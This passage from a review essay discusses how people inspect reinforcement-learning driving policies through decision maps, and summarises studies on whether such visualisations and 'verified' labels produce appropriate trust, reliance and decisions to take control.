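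Inspectors may also disagree with one another. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods of checking robot policies, describes human judgement as a direct reference to what a task is meant to achieve, but expensive and sometimes inconsistent. Groß and colleagues don't report how often two participants agreed about the same region.

### Choosing an earlier version of a policy

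Groß and colleagues also used the tool themselves to choose between two versions of a policy for Maze, their largest track. One came from the end of training and the other from 70% of the way through. They drew the Chosen Action glyphs for a car at rest and stacked the two versions.

In several cells, especially near the bottom of the track, the earlier policy drives towards the goal and the final one stands still. Q-Glyphs for the undecided regions show that the scores had shifted only slightly, but towards the wrong action. Groß and colleagues concluded that an engineer should use the earlier version.

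This fault is unusually easy to read from a map of single decisions, because an inspector can see it without following the closed loop. A car that is at rest and chooses not to accelerate stays in the same state and makes the same choice at the next step, so it never reaches the goal.

Choosing the earlier version requires more evidence, because the comparison covers only cars at rest and the final policy may have improved at other velocities. An engineer could get that evidence by running both versions from the same starting states and comparing how often they reach the goal.

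Their other two examples concern training settings. At a discount factor of 0.65, the lowest at which the car learned anything, it reached the goal from only two columns of the maze. All values outside 0.95 to 0.99 gave bad results in most of the track. To choose between 0.95 and 0.99, they looked at two cells in a dead end. The chosen action led out of it, but the Q-Glyphs showed that the scores of the other accelerations barely differed, so the car might have learned only to avoid a crash. They settled on 0.99.

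Two policies trained on River, a track with several goals, differed only in their random seed. During training, one happened to find the goal in the upper left first. It later drove there even when another goal was closer and it had to start out backwards. The other policy generally drove to the closest goal but stood still in some cells. An operator who approves a map of one policy therefore has no reason to expect the same map after retraining, even if only the seed changes.

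### Trust and reliance

Groß and colleagues conclude that Q-Glyphs help people judge policies better, "leading either to trust or the need to improve the training process". But the study measured only whether participants judged the policies correctly, not whether they would have let one drive.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes over-trust as a mismatch in which a system seems more trustworthy than it is, so people rely on it too much. Under-trust is the opposite mismatch, and leads people to avoid a system that would serve them well.

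Reliance is what people do with a system, which can differ from what they think of it. A participant could correctly mark a dangerous corner on the track and still deploy the policy, perhaps because of a deadline. Another might miss the corner but reject the policy for an unrelated reason. Checking is also a separate behaviour. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that researchers tend to assume people check a system less when they trust it more, although earlier studies had not tested this directly for everyday chatbot use.

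Some studies of explanations count higher trust as a success. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *Why?*, asked ten computer science students to compare PolicyExplainer, a tool that answers questions about an agent's choices with diagrams, with a tool that answers in text. The students found the diagrams easier to understand and rated them significantly higher for gaining trust. But the comparison used only one agent, a simulated taxi, and included no faulty taxi. A display that makes people trust every policy more would have produced the same result as one that helps them recognise a good policy. (The diagrams also come from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent, so they have the weakness of any surrogate.)

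One hypothesis in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) is that people who receive explanations will trust the agent more, although the participants' task was to identify why the agent had failed. Someone who has just learned why an agent fails may have good reason to trust it less. *xSRL* (2024) has a more suitable design because it includes both safe and unsafe agents, so the researchers can check whether people tell them apart.

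### When people take control

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, came closer to measuring reliance by asking people when they would take control away from a policy. They showed participants a few critical states, in which the choice of action matters a lot, rather than a map. Under one of their definitions, a state is critical if the policy's score for the best action exceeds its average score across actions by more than a chosen threshold. If three actions score 80, −90 and −90, the best is about 113 points above the average, so the state is critical. With scores of 80, 79 and 78, the difference is only 1 point, so the choice of action matters little.

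An exact decision map could include this measure. Inside a linear region where one action scores highest, both the best score and the average are linear functions, so the critical states form a polygon that a program can outline. The outline would help an inspector decide which borders to examine first. But it depends on the network's own scores, so it will leave out any dangerous situation that the network scores as harmless.

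The first experiment used Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. Huang and colleagues divided 72 people into six groups. One group read only that the policy won 95% of its games, while the other groups saw sets of critical states. One set was correct, and each of the others contained an error: a wrong action, a missing critical state, or a state that the policy wrongly treated as critical. Participants then looked at six situations, two of them critical, and said whether they would take over.

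When people saw the policy choose a wrong action, they trusted it less, were less willing to deploy it and were more likely to think it needed help. A missing critical state did not significantly worsen any of these ratings, although it meant that the policy would probably miss balls coming from above. This suggests that someone inspecting a decision map is more likely to notice a wrong colour than a missing band.

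Almost half of the participants would have taken control unnecessarily in a critical state, even after seeing the policy act correctly in similar situations. This under-trust tended to be less common than among people who knew only the winning percentage.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two networks to steer a car past slower traffic, one for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. The networks crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the less trained one failed in a few simple situations that the other handled. Sixty people each learned about both networks from either ten critical states per network, randomly chosen states, or a minute of driving.

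People who had seen the critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups did not make this distinction. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly, so asking people what they would do revealed more than asking how much they trusted the policy.

The critical states also made people less likely to take control whichever policy was driving, so people relied more on the worse policy too. Some of that extra reliance may have been justified, because the worse policy doesn't fail everywhere, but it fails in at least two of the seven critical situations in the test. Huang and colleagues analysed all seven together, so we can't tell whether people left the policy in control in the situations where it fails.

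They also leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense, though they suspect that it will fail in unfamiliar situations and that people shouldn't trust it. An inspector faces the same question when a policy with a good record has a strange-looking map. In other respects, the experiments differ from reading a verified map, because participants saw a handful of separate situations and only answered questions about taking over.

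### Do pictures create false confidence?

A 2020 study by Kaur and co-authors is a common source for the claim that people trust visual explanations too much. It found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and over-trusted the results, according to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) adds that people tend to take visual explanations, such as those from SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, at face value. People who have spent a long time building a model may also accept an explanation because it fits what they already believed.

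This evidence applies only partly to decision maps. SHAP measures how much each input mattered, which is easy to misread, whereas a verified map shows the action itself. Readers can reasonably take its colours at face value if the encoding matches the running policy. Their tendency to accept whatever fits their expectations is more relevant, because an inspector with no correct map for comparison has little besides expectations to judge by.

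Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) raised a related problem with saliency maps of agents that play Atari games. They argued that the explanations researchers drew from these maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They tested some of these explanations by changing the game and checking whether the agent responded as predicted. A decision map is less open to such explanations because it shows what the policy does, but readers still add their own reasons. Dethise and colleagues, for example, described Pensieve's choice of 300 kbps as safe behaviour, but the map could not show whether safety was the reason for that choice.

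Tal and Wansink made a broader claim in a 2014 study, that charts persuade people merely by looking scientific. More people in the study believed that a drug worked when the text came with a simple bar chart, although the chart only repeated two numbers. They ruled out better understanding as the cause because people who saw the chart were no better at recalling one of the numbers half an hour later.

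In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) doubted that this recall test measured understanding. They repeated the experiment four times, with 623 people in total, and added a better question. In one version, the drug cut the share of people who fell ill from 87% to 47%. Participants estimated how many of 20 people who would fall ill without the drug would still fall ill with it. The answer is about 11 (20 × 47/87).

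The chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. It seemed to improve understanding, though probably only slightly. FORRT's entry on *Blinded with science* in an atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the original study. A chart with two bars is much simpler than a decision map, so these experiments can't rule out that a map impresses people. But they do remove the best-known evidence that any scientific-looking picture will impress people.

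The evidence is stronger for written explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible text supporting an AI's answer without examining its logic. *Verification Without Distrust* describes similar results, including a case in clinical decision support where fuller explanations increased both trust and over-reliance. These studies concern single recommendations. A map contains no argument that it is correct, but a caption such as "the policy keeps the bit rate low to protect the buffer" does, so the caption may be riskier than the map. There is little research to settle this. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) found no systematic understanding of what makes people trust a visualisation.

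### The word "verified"

Tausch and colleagues tested whether a claim of formal verification makes people trust a system more. They asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an advisor at an online bank invest any part of it. Some participants were told nothing about the quality of their AI advisor. Others were told that their advisor was an AI certified by a well-known inspection agency, an AI that the bank had formally verified, or a certified human. Participants rated their trust and how well they felt they understood the advisor on scales from 1 to 5.

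| Advisor | Trust | Sense of understanding | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

People's trust and the amount they invested did not differ significantly between the three AI advisors. Tausch and colleagues emphasise the higher median investment with the verified AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance, partly because people favoured round numbers. The mean investment was €4,346 higher with the verified AI than with the AI without information, but the amounts varied so widely that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −€3,200 to +€11,900. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate increase in reliance, no increase, or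 a small decrease.

The one significant effect is more worrying, because people with the verified AI felt they understood it better even though the label told them almost nothing about how it chose investments. Tausch and colleagues asked participants whether they had an idea of how the system worked, but did not test whether that idea was right. If a verified map has the same effect, an operator might report no extra trust but still feel sure they know what the policy will do.

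People can also assume that a label covers more than it does. In this study, the proof concerned whether the AI took account of the client's preferences and did not cover profits. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier work in which a seal for the security and business practices of online shops led customers to expect better products. "Verified" on a decision map could similarly lead an operator to assume that the proof covers other values of the held inputs.

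This experiment can tell us only so much about maps, because participants were mostly lay people, the money was imaginary, and they saw a label with a short description instead of a picture of the AI's decisions. They also may not have known what formal verification was. Tausch and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which a seal for mathematical proof also failed to raise trust. The outcome did affect trust, which was much higher after a gain of 10% a year than after a loss of 3%, although the text attributed the result partly to the market.

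*LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that formally verifies a mathematical proof written in ordinary language and shows how it interpreted each step. When students were unsure of a proof, seeing that the tool had verified it did not immediately make them more confident. Their confidence grew mainly as they checked that each step matched what they had meant. An engineer could check a map in the same way, by comparing its held inputs and action rule with the deployed system. This takes effort, however, and the students had written or studied the proofs themselves.

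Other people may trust a map without checking it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews said they would accept its summaries without checking them. Most of them had found it easy to use. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students took an "expert-verified" label on their AI-written study materials as a sign of quality because they knew the tutor behind it. The paper warns that such a label can remain in place after the checking has become careless. A map could mislead in the same way if it stayed on file after the policy had been retrained.

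There seems to be no published experiment that gives people a verified decision map and measures whether they rely on the policy more than they should. An experiment could show everyone the same map, telling half of them that it comes from a proof and the other half that it comes from samples. Participants would then decide whether to let the policy act in various states, some on the slice and some at other values of the held inputs. A proof justifies more reliance than samples do only on the slice, so any increase elsewhere would be false confidence. With about 170 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of people who rely on the policy off the slice.
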